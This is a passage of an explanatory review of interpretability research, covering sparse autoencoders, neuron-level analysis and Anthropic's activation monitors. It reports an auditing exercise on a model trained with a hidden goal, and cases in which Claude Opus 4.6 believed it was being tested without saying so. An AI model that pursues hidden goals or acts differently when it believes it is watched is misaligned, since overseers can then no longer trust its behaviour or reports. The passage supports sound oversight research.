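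The distinction fits most of the evidence and suggests a sensible division of labor, though the five people who defend it have a stake in it because they had published the headline method a year earlier. Discovery also requires testing the chosen latents on headlines not used in the search, a precaution the 2012 tests lacked.

An auditing exercise by a different group gives some support. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The team that could only converse with the model failed. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* summarizes a later comparison of eight techniques, in which searching the training data and examining latents were the most effective. Keyword searches worked only for people who already knew what to look for. However, the investigators in this comparison knew the hidden goal when they judged the techniques.

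### Original units again, starting with a vision model

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a summary for a wider audience, presented latents as "better units of analysis than individual neurons". Bricken and colleagues had reason to think so, because the median neuron in their small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early.

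The argument from vision is the most relevant to the cat unit. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units. This became a standard illustration of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now considers that reading mistaken, because no later unit recovers the car from that combination of dog units.

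He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same images, but with later improvements that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, where larger networks had separate units for different kinds of car. The smallest networks did not have the most units that mixed unrelated things, as they should have if a shortage of units causes the mixing.

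This is a serious challenge to superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's mixed units. However, the improved network is a different network, so its clean units do not show that the original's units are clean. Cammarata reports that the original design still produces messy late layers when he retrains it, and he interprets their units as having spread into neighboring subjects rather than unrelated ones. That interpretation depends on what counts as related, which was also the difficulty with the white ellipsoids and jets in 2017. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. To choose between latents and units for a given layer, researchers would want to score both on the same images with the same test.

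The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its unit activations to zero for each input raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mainly on a few strong activations even without an added autoencoder. Most units had one role or one clearly dominant role. Given a written description of a unit, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it.

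The comparison examples behind that last figure were random, as in the 2012 cat test, and random text rarely includes near misses. A description like "cities in Colorado" might score well even if the unit responded to cities everywhere. Both studies are by researchers at Goodfire, a startup that had discussed a possible acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

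Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose units by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Latents had shown the same limitation, since classifiers trained on labels are hard to beat.

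### Use in late 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in 2025, after the comparisons with simple baselines. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, described a wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks towards problems on which it could measure progress directly.

Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders, and its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* calls them valuable for studying safety-related behavior, such as a model's awareness that someone is testing it. The post also describes two practical problems. Because an autoencoder gives a separate set of active latents for every token, a short conversation can produce thousands of activations to read. Many of these activations concern only grammar or particular words.

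One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged latents as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out the turn from among ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the ordinary latents, because averaging loses the exact wording.

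A more radical change replaces the latents with text that people can read directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description, which serves as the autoencoder's hidden layer. Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

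In an October 2026 survey of the field, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers test separately whether an autoencoder recovers known features, produces latents with accurate descriptions, identifies what a model computes, and helps with a practical task. A latent can remain useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into interpretable components and now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already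 runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.
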